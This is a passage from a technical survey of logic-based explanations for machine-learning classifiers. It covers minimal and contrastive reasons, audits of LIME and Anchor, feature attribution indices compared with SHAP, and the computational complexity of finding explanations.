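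The formula also helps when data are missing. Suppose the lender doesn't know the applicant's savings. The savings-first tree can't get past its first test, but the formula gives approval because $E \wedge S$ is true. If employment is unknown instead, neither term can be evaluated alone, but filling in her high salary and high savings reduces the formula to $E \vee \neg E$. This is always true, so the method still gives approval. McTavish and colleagues deleted each feature value with a probability of 50% in four datasets. Their method could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many inputs as following the path.

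Anyone who takes the applicant's reasons from this short formula will miss {S,V}, so McTavish and colleagues use the full list of prime implicants when they want every sufficient condition.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that the method does unnecessary computation. For any $r$, they construct a tree with $2r+1$ features and $6r+3$ nodes in which one instance has at least $2^r$ minimal sufficient reasons. With $r = 20$, the tree has only 123 nodes, but Quine–McCluskey has to list more than a million prime implicants before it can select any. They show that one can instead find an explanation, classify inputs with missing values and compare two trees directly, in time polynomial in the size of the trees.

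They also point out that a function can have several shortest formulas. For example, "$x$, $y$ and $z$ are not all equal" is equivalent both to $(x \wedge \neg y) \vee (y \wedge \neg z) \vee (z \wedge \neg x)$ and to the same formula with every literal negated. If a program can return either, it may wrongly report that two equivalent trees differ. McTavish and colleagues avoid this by requiring the program to sort the prime implicants and always make the same choice. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that programming languages guarantee the same choice, and note that comparing the full sorted lists of prime implicants would make the requirement unnecessary.

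McTavish and colleagues expect the computation to be manageable for the small trees they have in mind, since a tree with few leaves has few variables. That seems reasonable. A short formula for the whole classifier is useful in itself, but someone who only wants to explain one decision doesn't need it.

Neither side defends the raw path as a minimal explanation, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what "interpretable" means. A person who has the savings-first tree can compare its branches and work out that savings don't matter for employed applicants, which would be hopeless with a large neural network. Izza and colleagues themselves conclude that trees can justifiably be called interpretable because rigorous explanations are efficient to compute. The experiments are good evidence against reading a path as an explanation, but not a reason to prefer an opaque model to a tree.

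### Auditing LIME and Anchor

A tree path may include conditions the decision doesn't need, but it never leaves out one that it does. A heuristic explanation can have either fault. LIME, one of the best-known heuristic tools, makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results to show which features seem to matter most nearby. Anchor looks for a short rule that nearly always gives the same class on similar inputs. Neither tool checks the whole feature space.

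Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked heuristic explanations of boosted trees, which add up scores from many small trees and pick the class with the highest total. Their toy example classifies animals and has only one tree per class, each testing a single feature. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The same is true of a toad in the dataset, but the model classifies the toad as an amphibian.

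The explanation fails because it leaves out the tail. An animal without a tail gets an amphibian score of 0.0079. The reptile score is 0.0290 for a venomous animal and −0.0445 for any other. The toad has neither tail nor venom, so its amphibian score is higher than its reptile score. A correct minimal explanation for the pit viper lists no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. When these features are fixed, every other class scores below −0.05, which is less than the lowest possible reptile score. The explanation therefore doesn't need to include venom, even though venom is the only feature that affects the reptile score.

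For the full audit, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class, and ran both tools on every distinct input. They encoded each classifier as logical constraints and used a solver to check whether any input matching an explanation received a different class. If one did, the explanation was incorrect. Otherwise, they tried to drop features from it. The explanation was redundant if they succeeded and exact if they didn't.

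| Dataset | Inputs | LIME: incorrect | LIME: redundant | LIME: exact | Anchor: incorrect | Anchor: redundant | Anchor: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
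| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On four of the five datasets, most explanations from both tools were incorrect. Lending was the exception, probably because its decisions depend on very few features (its minimal reasons averaged 1.4).

Redundancy was a much smaller problem, especially for Anchor, whose explanations were usually too short. On the German credit data they averaged 2.2 features, while the minimal reasons that replaced them averaged 9.0. Someone comparing the two by length would prefer Anchor's explanations, although nearly all of them were incorrect. LIME needs a target length, and Ignatiev and colleagues gave it the length of an existing minimal reason. Its explanations were therefore long enough to be correct, but LIME often selected the wrong features.

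This standard is stricter than what the tools are designed to meet, since LIME's weights aren't meant as a guarantee and Anchor is designed only to find a rule that is reliable near the instance. Some of the counterexamples may also be combinations of feature values that never occur. The toad is in the dataset, but the percentages don't show how many of the others are. Many users probably read these explanations as sufficient conditions, and the audit shows that this is a mistake, but the explanations may still be useful as rough guides to what matters near the instance. The audit also covers only one kind of classifier.

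Ignatiev and colleagues could repair the incorrect explanations with the deletion procedure. They first try to drop the features that aren't in the heuristic explanation, so as to keep more of the ones that are. Another minimal reason may still be closer to the original explanation.

### Surplus precision

Minimality removes whole features but keeps the rest fixed at the instance's exact values. Suppose the lender's classifier takes salary as an amount and counts 30,000 or more as high. The applicant earns 52,300, so the reason {E,S} now reads "she is employed and her salary is 52,300". She can't tell from this whether she would still have got the loan if she earned 100 less.

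Space explanations, discussed in the previous section, avoid this by allowing any logical formula. A less drastic solution keeps one condition per feature but replaces "equals" with a range or a list of values.

Tree paths already contain such ranges. In an example from Izza and colleagues, a tree predicts reoffending from a person's age, prior offences and juvenile crimes. It predicts "yes" for a 25-year-old with two priors and no juvenile crimes. Given his age and priors, juvenile crimes don't affect the prediction, so the minimal reason is that he has exactly two priors and is exactly 25. The tests on his path give a more useful version, that he has two or three priors and is at most 25.

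Even this is more specific than necessary. The path includes the limit of three only because the tree's first test separates out people with more than three priors, and the tree predicts "yes" for all of them anyway. "At least two priors and at most 25 years old" would therefore also be sufficient. Izza and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2022 and left it for future work.

In 2024, Izza and co-authors developed it into *inflated explanations*. They start with a minimal sufficient reason $X$ and give each feature $i$ in it a set $E_i$ of allowed values, which must include the instance's own value $v_i$. The explanation has to guarantee the class for all the allowed values together:

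$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i \in E_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c.$$

They then enlarge the sets until adding another value to any of them would break the guarantee. For a numerical feature, the set is normally an interval. The explanation for the lender's applicant is "employed, with a salary of at least 30,000".

When features interact, the result depends on which feature we widen first. Suppose a second lender approves anyone whose salary and savings add up to at least 60,000, and an applicant has a salary of 52,300 and savings of 18,000. Both features are necessary. Widening salary first gives a salary of at least 42,000 and savings of at least 18,000, while widening savings first gives a salary of at least 52,300 and savings of at least 7,700. We could also lower the salary limit only to 45,000 and then lower the savings limit to 15,000.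 Each pair of limits adds up to 60,000, so we can't lower either limit without raising the other.

In 2025, Izza and co-authors proposed choosing a *most general explanation*, which covers as much of the feature space as possible, and showed how to find one for tree ensembles. If the second lender's form accepts salaries and savings from 0 to 100,000, the explanation with limits of 42,000 and 18,000 covers

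$$0.58 \times 0.82 \approx 47.6\%$$

of the feature space. The one with limits of 52,300 and 7,700 covers about 44.0%, so the wider salary range wins. This gives a principled way to pick a single explanation, although the largest region isn't necessarily where most of the applicants are.

For non-binary features, Ji and Darwiche (2023) reverse the two steps, widening the values first and then minimising the features. They consider all conditions that allow a set of values for each feature, are true of the instance and guarantee its class. They keep the weakest, meaning those that no other such condition strictly covers. They then discard any whose features strictly include those of another condition they kept.

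The final step matters because allowing more values for one feature can require fixing the value of another. For example, a lender with three salary bands might approve everyone with a high salary, and people with a medium salary if their savings are high. For an applicant with a high salary and high savings, "high salary" is a sufficient condition, and so is "medium or high salary, with high savings". Neither condition implies the other. Ji and Darwiche keep only "high salary", because it uses fewer features. The applicant gets the simpler explanation, but she doesn't learn from it that a medium salary would have been enough with her savings.

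## Why one decision has many minimal reasons

The lender's applicant has two minimal sufficient reasons for her approval, {E,S} and {S,V}. The more ways an instance can qualify for its class, the more minimal reasons it has. The number of minimal reasons can grow very quickly as features are added.

Suppose a classifier has $n$ yes-or-no features, where $n$ is odd, and answers yes if more than half of them are true. In the instance all of them are true, so the vote is unanimous. If we fix $m$ of the features, the worst that can happen is that all the others turn false, which leaves $m$ votes for yes and $n-m$ against. The fixed features therefore guarantee a yes exactly when $m > n-m$, and it doesn't matter which features they are. Every set of $(n+1)/2$ features is a minimal sufficient reason, and no other set is, so there are

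$$\binom{n}{(n+1)/2}$$

of them. That makes 3 reasons for three features, 126 for nine and 352,716 for 21. No decision with $n$ features can have more. No minimal reason contains another, and Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that a family of sets with this property can't be any larger.

The number of minimal reasons also depends on the instance. If six of the nine features are true, any five of those six form a minimal reason, so there are six reasons. If only five are true, there is one.

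Decisions by learned classifiers usually have far fewer minimal reasons than the maximum, but having more than one is still normal. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, trained boosted trees on six datasets and listed every minimal reason for every instance. The average number of reasons per instance was 1.8 for Lending, 2.5 for COMPAS, 8.1 for a spam dataset, 9.4 for Adult, 16.4 for Recidivism and 59.2 for German credit.

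### Contrastive explanations

The applicant could also ask what would have changed the lender's decision. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that, if changed together while the others stay fixed, would change the output. The applicant has two. One is {S}, because the lender would have rejected her if her salary were low. The other is {E,V}, because either her job or her savings is enough for approval alongside her salary, but the lender would have rejected her if she had neither.

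In symbols, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all features. A set $Y$ can change the output if

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{F} \setminus Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c,$$

and it is a contrastive explanation if no proper subset of it can. The formula is the denial that $\mathcal{F} \setminus Y$ is sufficient. So a set can change the output exactly when the features outside it don't guarantee the class.

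For a decision tree with yes-or-no features, we can read all the contrastive explanations off the paths, using a method from *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021). We take each path that ends in the other class, note which of its tests the instance fails, and keep the minimal sets. The lender's savings-first tree has three paths to rejection. The applicant fails only the salary test on the first, salary and savings on the second, and employment and savings on the third. This gives {S}, {S,V} and {E,V}. We discard {S,V} because it contains {S}. A decision can't have more contrastive explanations than the tree has paths, although, as we have seen, the number of minimal sufficient reasons can be exponential in the size of the tree.

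Contrastive explanations can expose odd behaviour in a classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues trained 100 boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes produced by a neural network. For one real image of a 6, many single pixels near the edge were contrastive explanations, so changing any one of them could make the classifier call the image fake. The fakes tended to have a few grey pixels at the edges, which real images rarely have, and the classifier had come to rely on this defect.

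### Each list determines the other

The applicant's minimal reasons are {E,S} and {S,V}, and her contrastive explanations are {S} and {E,V}. Each list can be worked out from the other. A set *hits* a family of sets if it shares at least one feature with every member of the family. It is a *minimal hitting set* if it hits the family and none of its proper subsets do. Ignatiev and colleagues show that the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

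To prove the first half, we show that a set $X$ is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation.

- Suppose $X$ misses some contrastive explanation $Y$. Then $X$ lies within $\mathcal{F} \setminus Y$, which is not sufficient, so by monotonicity $X$ is not sufficient either.
- Suppose $X$ is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with the instance on $X$ and has a different class. The features on which this input differs from the instance can change the output, so they include a contrastive explanation, and $X$ misses it.

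The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Conversely, changing the features in $Y$ can change the output exactly when $\mathcal{F} \setminus Y$ is not sufficient. A set is not sufficient exactly when it contains no minimal reason, so this condition holds exactly when $Y$ hits every minimal reason.

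In the example, a set that hits both {S} and {E,V} must contain S and at least one of E and V, so the minimal ones are {E,S} and {S,V}. A set that hits both of these must contain S or both E and V, so the minimal ones are {S} and {E,V} again.

To prove this, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the two kinds of explanation into minimal sets of contradictory constraints and minimal sets of constraints whose removal ends the contradiction, and then cite Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of how to diagnose faulty systems. They point out that the duality holds only when a change may lead to any other class. With three or more classes, someone may want to know why the output was A rather than B. One can compute a minimal change that leads to B, but such changes don't determine the minimal reasons for A.

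The number of minimal reasons for a decision can be very different from the number of contrastive explanations. Suppose a lender has 20 requirements and accepts either of two documents as proof of each. If an applicant supplies all 40 documents, her approval has 20 contrastive explanations, each consisting of the two documents for one requirement. A minimal reason takes one document for each requirement, so there are $2^{20}$ minimal reasons, which is more than a million.

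### Listing all the reasons

Running the deletion procedure with different feature orders can produce different minimal reasons, but many orders lead to the same one, and nothing indicates when the list is complete. The duality solves both problems. Marques-Silva (2024) writes in *Logic-Based Explainability* that enumeration for most kinds of model relies on an adaptation of the MARCO algorithm, which Mark Liffiton and colleagues designed to find minimal contradictory sets of constraints.

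1. Pick a set of features that contains none of the minimal reasons found so far and hits all the contrastive explanations found so far. If there is no such set, stop.
2. Ask the oracle whether the set is sufficient.
3. If it is, run the deletion procedure on it. The result is a new minimal reason, because the set contained none of the old ones.
4. If it isn't, add further features one at a time, keeping each one that leaves the set insufficient. The features that remain outside form a contrastive explanation. It is new, because the set from step 1 hits all the old ones and misses this one.
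5. Return to step 1.

Step 1 is a logic problem that doesn't involve the classifier, and an ordinary satisfiability solver can handle it. If the solver always picks a set that can't take any more features, step 4 has none to add. The algorithm might then run like this for the lender's applicant.

| Round | Set picked | Sufficient? | Found | Condition on later sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {E,S,V,T} | yes | reason {E,S} | not both E and S |
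| 2 | {S,V,T} | yes | reason {S,V} | not both S and V |
| 3 | {E,V,T} | no | contrastive explanation {S} | must include S |
| 4 | {S,T} | no | contrastive explanation {E,V} | must include E or V |
| 5 | none left | | | |

In round 5 a set would need S together with E or V, but the first two conditions forbid both combinations.

When the algorithm stops, both lists are complete. A missing minimal reason would contain none of the others and would hit every contrastive explanation, so step 1 could still have picked it. If a contrastive explanation were missing, step 1 could have picked all the features outside it. If we stop the algorithm early, everything it has found is still correct.

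However, the algorithm has to find all the contrastive explanations even if we only want the reasons. Suppose another lender offers 20 routes to approval, each requiring two documents of its own. An applicant with all 40 documents has only 20 minimal reasons but more than a million contrastive explanations, because to be denied she would have to lose one document from every route, and there are 2^20 ways to choose them.

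This didn't cause serious trouble in the experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues, who used a method based on the same duality. On the German credit data, the average instance had 59.2 minimal reasons and 66.8 contrastive explanations, and finding them all took about 748 oracle calls and 17 seconds. The average time on each of the other five datasets was three seconds or less. But these classifiers were fairly small, with 50 trees of depth three per class.

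### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and *necessary* if it belongs to all of them. For the lender's applicant, S is necessary, E and V are relevant but not necessary, and T is neither. When three or more features decide by majority vote and all agree, every feature is relevant and none is necessary. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses the three-feature vote as an example and adds a fourth feature, which is irrelevant because the classifier ignores it.

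We can also define both terms through contrastive explanations. As Marques-Silva notes, a feature is in some minimal reason exactly when it is in some contrastive explanation. This follows from the duality, because if a member of a minimal hitting set were not the only one to hit some set in the family, we could remove it. A feature is necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive explanation by itself, as S does. The edge pixels in the image of the 6 were therefore necessary, and every minimal reason for calling that image real had to include all of them.

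Testing whether a feature is necessary takes one oracle call. We fix every other feature and ask whether the class can change. Relevance is harder to test. Huang and colleagues show that a feature $t$ belongs to every minimal reason inside a set $X$ if $X$ is sufficient but $X \setminus \{t\}$ isn't. Finding one such $X$ proves that $t$ is relevant, but there may be exponentially many sets to search. They also prove that testing relevance is computationally hard even for some classifiers for which it is easy to check whether a single set is sufficient.

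One use of these tests is to find out whether a sensitive feature affected a decision. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, describe a university's decision to admit an applicant called Luna. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown. She has four minimal reasons, each of which combines her hometown with one of these pairs:

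- exam and grades;
- exam and work experience;
- exam and previous application;
- grades and work experience.

Her hometown is necessary, and the university would have rejected her if she had come from somewhere poorer, so Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased. Any minimal reason the university gave her would reveal her hometown's role. A sensitive feature that is relevant but not necessary is easier to hide, because the university could choose a reason that leaves it out. An auditor who sees only one reason per decision can't tell whether the university has done this.

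### Which reasons to report

The option that takes the least computation is to report whichever minimal reason the explainer finds first. That reason is correct and usually short, and it may be all a developer needs when checking a suspicious decision. But the choice is arbitrary, because it depends on the order in which the deletion procedure tries the features, which may have nothing to do with the classifier or the person asking.

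*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) uses a loan example to show how little one reason can tell an applicant. The lender approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three minimal reasons for her approval: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. If she hears only about her age and purpose, she can't tell whether her credit score played any role, although it would have been enough by itself.

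Reporting a smallest reason would at least rule out {age, purpose} here. A smallest reason gives the reader less to remember and, when the features are yes-or-no, covers the most inputs. Since every reason hits every contrastive explanation, a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations is a smallest reason. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) observes that computing this set is often more efficient than searching for a smallest reason directly, although the problem is still hard in the worst case. But ties are common. Credit score and bank balance tie in this example, {E,S} and {S,V} tie for the first lender's applicant, and all 126 reasons tie in the nine-feature vote.

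Preferences could break these ties. Biradar and colleagues mention 2022 work by Gilles Audemard and others, who select a minimal reason according to a preference over explanations. One simple method is to have the deletion procedure try to remove the least wanted features first, so that it drops them whenever it can. An applicant might prefer reasons that mention only things she can document. But someone has to choose the preferences. A lender that prefers reasons without sensitive features would get the misleading explanations described above, though each would be formally correct.

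Reporting all the reasons avoids having to choose among them, and is probably the best option when there are only two or three. Readers are unlikely to get through 59, and Biradar and colleagues object that a full list can be incomprehensible.

The complete reason joins all the minimal reasons into one formula, and it can be much shorter than the list. For the applicant with 40 documents, it says that she has at least one of the two documents for each of the 20 requirements, which replaces more than a million separate reasons. Written in this form, as a conjunction of alternatives, it also displays the contrastive explanations. In $S \wedge (E \vee V)$ they are the two parts joined by "and". Luna's complete reason is

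$$\text{hometown} \wedge (\text{exam} \vee \text{grades}) \wedge (\text{exam} \vee \text{work}) \wedge (\text{applied before} \vee \text{grades} \vee \text{work}),$$

which is accurate, but most applicants would struggle to see what it implies. And the formula isn't always short. For the nine-feature vote, writing it as a conjunction of alternatives takes 126 parts, although "at least five of the nine are true" says the same thing.

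### Scoring the features

Many users of explanation tools expect a score for each feature. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, describe *formal feature attribution*, which gives each feature the share of minimal reasons that contain it. If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all minimal reasons for the decision, then

$$\text{ffa}(i) = \frac{|\{X \in \mathbb{A} : i \in X\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}.$$

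Necessary features score 1 and irrelevant features score 0. The features with a positive score form a sufficient set, but it is usually much larger than any minimal reason.

Biradar and colleagues study three other scores. Two come from game theory, where they use minimal winning coalitions, instead of minimal reasons, to measure the power of voters or players. The *Holler–Packel index* counts the minimal reasons that contain a feature. The *Deegan–Packel index* counts them too, but a reason with $k$ features adds only $1/k$. The *responsibility index*, adapted from a measure of causal strength, is $1/k$ for the smallest minimal reason that contains the feature. The scores for the two lenders' applicants are as follows.

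| Feature | Formal feature attribution | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First lender* | | | | |
| S | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| E, V | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Lender of Biradar and colleagues* | | | | |
| credit score, bank balance | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| age, purpose | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Holler–Packel gives credit score and age the same score, although Biradar and colleagues use this example to argue that credit score matters more. Responsibility gives the same score to salary, which is necessary, and employment, which isn't. Deegan–Packel ranks both pairs correctly. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021), which applies the same index to minimal causes, notes that the index accounts for both the size and the number of causes. However, a feature that appears in more reasons can get a lower score. For example,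 a feature that appears in three reasons, each with four features, gets 3/4, while a feature that is a reason by itself gets 1.

Biradar and colleagues justify the indices by listing properties that a score should have and proving that only one index has them all. Each of the three indices gives zero to a feature that is in no minimal reason, and none depends on how we number the features. Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel also satisfy *minimal monotonicity*, which means that a feature's score in one decision is at least as high as in another if the minimal reasons that contain it in the first include all those that contain it in the second. The two scores are therefore equal if the same minimal reasons contain the feature in both decisions.

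The final property fixes the sum of the scores. For Deegan–Packel, the scores must add up to the number of minimal reasons, as if one point per reason were divided equally among its features. For Holler–Packel, they must add up to the sum, over all features, of the number of minimal reasons containing each feature. That is the sum of the Holler–Packel scores, so requiring this total comes close to assuming those scores from the start.

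Biradar and colleagues prove that the scores cannot always add up to 1 if they also satisfy the other properties, so we cannot always read them as percentages. Suppose one lender approves anyone with a high salary, and another approves anyone with a high salary or high savings. For an applicant with both, the first lender's decision has the single reason {S}, so S must get the full score of 1. The second lender's decision has the reasons {S} and {V}. The only reason that contains S is still {S}, so minimal monotonicity requires S to score 1 again. By the same argument, V must score 1, so the total is 2.

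Biradar and colleagues say that formal feature attribution corresponds exactly to Holler–Packel. The two rank features identically within a single decision, but formal feature attribution divides by the number of reasons, which breaks minimal monotonicity. In this example, the formal attribution of S falls from 1 to 1/2 because savings are another route to approval.

They also tested the indices on classifiers that other researchers had designed to deceive LIME and SHAP, another popular scoring tool. Such a classifier first predicts whether an input is real data. If so, it decides by a sensitive feature such as race, and otherwise by harmless features. LIME and SHAP examine many artificial inputs, for which the classifier uses the harmless features. In one test on the COMPAS data, race determined nearly every decision on real data, but LIME never ranked it among the top three features. Holler–Packel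 and Deegan–Packel ranked it first in 84.5% of cases, and responsibility in 92.1%. In a similar test, SHAP ranked race first in 41.6% of cases, compared with 86.7% for Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel and 94.6% for responsibility.

Responsibility's figures are higher partly because of ties, since it also ranked each of the two harmless features first in about 60% of cases. The minimal reasons themselves would probably have revealed race too, so the test supports exact reasoning more than any particular way of turning reasons into scores.

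All these scores lose information about which features work together. Suppose one decision has the minimal reasons {1,2} and {3,4}, and another has {1,3} and {2,4}. All four methods give each feature the same score in both decisions, so you can't tell from the scores that features 1 and 2 are enough for the first decision but not for the second.

### The comparison with SHAP

SHAP adapts the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Start with no features fixed and fix them one at a time at the instance's values. After each step, compute the average output over all inputs that match the fixed features. A feature's score is the change in this average when we fix it, averaged over all possible orders. If $v(X)$ is the average output with the features in $X$ fixed and there are $m$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

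$$\sum_{X \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|X|!\,(m-|X|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(X \cup \{i\}) - v(X)\big].$$

SHAP scores can conflict with minimal reasons, as in Marques-Silva's example of a regression tree with three features. The first two can be 0 or 1, and the third can be 0, 1 or 2. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is always 1/2. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 0 unless $x_3 = 1$, in which case it is 9/2 when $x_2 = 0$ and 9/4 when $x_2 = 1$. For the instance (1, 1, 2), the output is 1/2, and the only minimal reason is {feature 1}, because $x_1 = 1$ guarantees that output and the other two values together do not. Yet with all twelve inputs equally likely, the exact SHAP score is 0 for feature 1, the only relevant feature, while the irrelevant features 2 and 3 score −0.0625 and −0.25.

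Feature 1 gets zero because its effects across the six orders add up to zero. The average output over all inputs is 13/16. In two orders feature 1 comes first, and fixing it lowers the average to 1/2, a change of −5/16. In one order it comes straight after feature 2, and fixing it changes the average by −1/8. In the other three orders feature 3 comes earlier and has already lowered the average to 1/4, so fixing feature 1 raises it by 1/4.

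In the example, Marques-Silva treats outputs as the same if they differ by at most 1/2. This tolerance is too large, because an output of 0 would then count as unchanged and feature 3 would be a minimal reason by itself. The example works with any smaller tolerance.

For the first lender's applicant, the same problem arises without a tolerance. If all sixteen possible applicants are equally likely and approval counts as 1, her SHAP scores are 3/8 for salary, 1/8 for savings, 0 for employment and 0 for the tax rate. Employment is part of the reason {E,S}, yet it scores the same as the tax rate, which the classifier never uses.

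A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores have a different purpose, which is to divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features. In the regression tree, they do add up to 1/2 − 13/16 = −0.3125. Knowing that $x_3 = 2$ rules out the two large outputs, so it lowers the expected output until we learn that $x_1 = 1$. Similarly, the lender approves half of employed applicants and half of unemployed ones, so a job by itself doesn't change an applicant's chance of approval, while high savings raise it from 1/2 to 3/4. The minimal reasons don't show this difference because they treat employment and savings alike.

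This reply seems right, but it doesn't help people who take a score of zero to mean that a feature had no effect on the decision, which Marques-Silva reports is the accepted reading. He concludes that the scores mislead human decision-makers. Still, the scores are related to formal explanations. In the experiment with real and fake digits, Ignatiev and colleagues collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations for each image. These pixels made up about 7% of the image on average, but when the same number of pixels was taken from the top of SHAP's ranking, 40% of those were among them.

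By 2026 Marques-Silva attributed the flaw to the function $v$, not to Shapley's way of dividing the total. In 2025 he, Olivier Létoffé and Xuanxiang Huang had proposed basing $v$ on sufficiency. In the simplest version, $v(X)$ is 1 if $X$ is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. A feature's score is then the share of feature orderings in which fixing that feature turns the set from insufficient to sufficient. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

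For the regression tree, feature 1 now scores 1 and the others score 0. For the lender's applicant, salary scores 2/3, employment and savings score 1/6 each, and the tax rate scores 0. These scores always add up to 1, so the impossibility result implies that they violate minimal monotonicity. For the lender that approves anyone with a high salary or high savings, S scores only 1/2, although it is a reason by itself.

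Two papers by the same three researchers, from 2025 and April 2026, develop this into a practical alternative to the SHAP tool. To keep the computation manageable, they adopt a method that checks sufficiency only against a sample of the model's behaviour, such as its training data. A set can therefore count as sufficient even if an input outside the sample would get a different output.

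## How hard it is to find a minimal reason and a smallest one

Checking sufficiency over the whole feature space usually takes more computation than checking it against a sample. How much more depends on the kind of classifier and on the task. We might want to:

- check whether a given set of features is sufficient;
- find one minimal sufficient reason;
- find a smallest sufficient reason.

Trying every possibility doesn't work for long forms. With 60 yes-or-no features, fixing a set of ten leaves $2^{50}$ inputs to check, about a million billion, and there are $2^{60}$ sets. Methods that avoid nearly all of this work exist for some classifiers, but probably not for others.

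### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm form the class P. Here the input is the instance and a description of the classifier, such as a tree or a list of weights.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time. For example, "Does this classifier reject anyone?" is in NP because a single rejected applicant proves a "yes". The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof. Checking sufficiency is in coNP because one counterexample proves a "no", as when an employed applicant with a low salary proves that {E} is not sufficient for the lender's applicant. A "yes" is a claim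 about all the matching inputs, and nobody knows a short way to prove it in general.

To study smallest reasons, researchers ask whether there is a sufficient set with at most $k$ features. Trying $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on then gives the smallest size. We can support a "yes" answer by giving the set, but checking that it is sufficient may also be hard. Problems of the form "is there an $X$ such that for every $Y$ ..." make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If we can check a set in polynomial time, the set itself is a short proof and the problem is in NP.

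A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists and that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder still. The hardness results below depend on these two beliefs, and nobody has proved either.

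### One check per feature

The deletion procedure finds a minimal reason with one sufficiency check per feature. If each check takes polynomial time, so does finding a minimal reason, however many minimal reasons there are.

When it is hard to check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, it is usually also hard to find a minimal one. The empty set is a minimal reason exactly when the classifier gives every input the same class, so a fast algorithm for finding minimal reasons would also be a fast test for whether a classifier is constant. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) base many of the hardness proofs in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* on this connection.

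The deletion procedure may not find a smallest reason, because it stops at whichever minimal reason its feature order leads to. As Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) explain in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, finding a smallest reason can require a search through exponentially many sets of features. This search is the only difficulty for a decision tree, but for a neural network, checking each set is also hard.

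### Largest weights first

Some classifiers allow us to skip the search. A *perceptron*, or linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a perceptron with four features accepts when

$$5a + 3b + 2c + d \geq 6,$$

and all four features are 1 in the instance. If we fix some of them, the worst the others can do is turn to 0. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when its own weights add up to at least 6, which gives four minimal reasons: {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d} and {b,c,d}.

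To find a smallest reason, we add features from the largest weight down until the total is high enough. Feature $a$ gives 5 and $b$ brings the total to 8, so we stop at {a,b}. The deletion procedure may do worse. If it tries removing $a$ first, the other three weights still add up to 6, so it drops $a$ and then has to keep all three of $b$, $c$ and $d$. This happens in the six of the 24 orders that begin with $a$, while the other 18 end with a two-feature reason.

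Barceló and colleagues prove that the largest-first method works for every perceptron. In the worst case, a free feature takes the value that lowers the total most. Fixing the feature at the instance's value prevents this loss, which may be zero. If we rank features by the loss prevented, then replacing a feature in a sufficient set with a higher-ranked one outside it never lowers the guaranteed total. Some smallest reason therefore consists of the highest-ranked features, and finding it takes little more than sorting.

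### Why trees are harder

A computer can quickly check whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision tree's decision, so minimal reasons are also easy to find. But Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree's decision has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features.

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* gives a polynomial-time method for listing a tree's contrastive explanations. The hard part is finding a smallest set that hits all of them, which is NP-complete.

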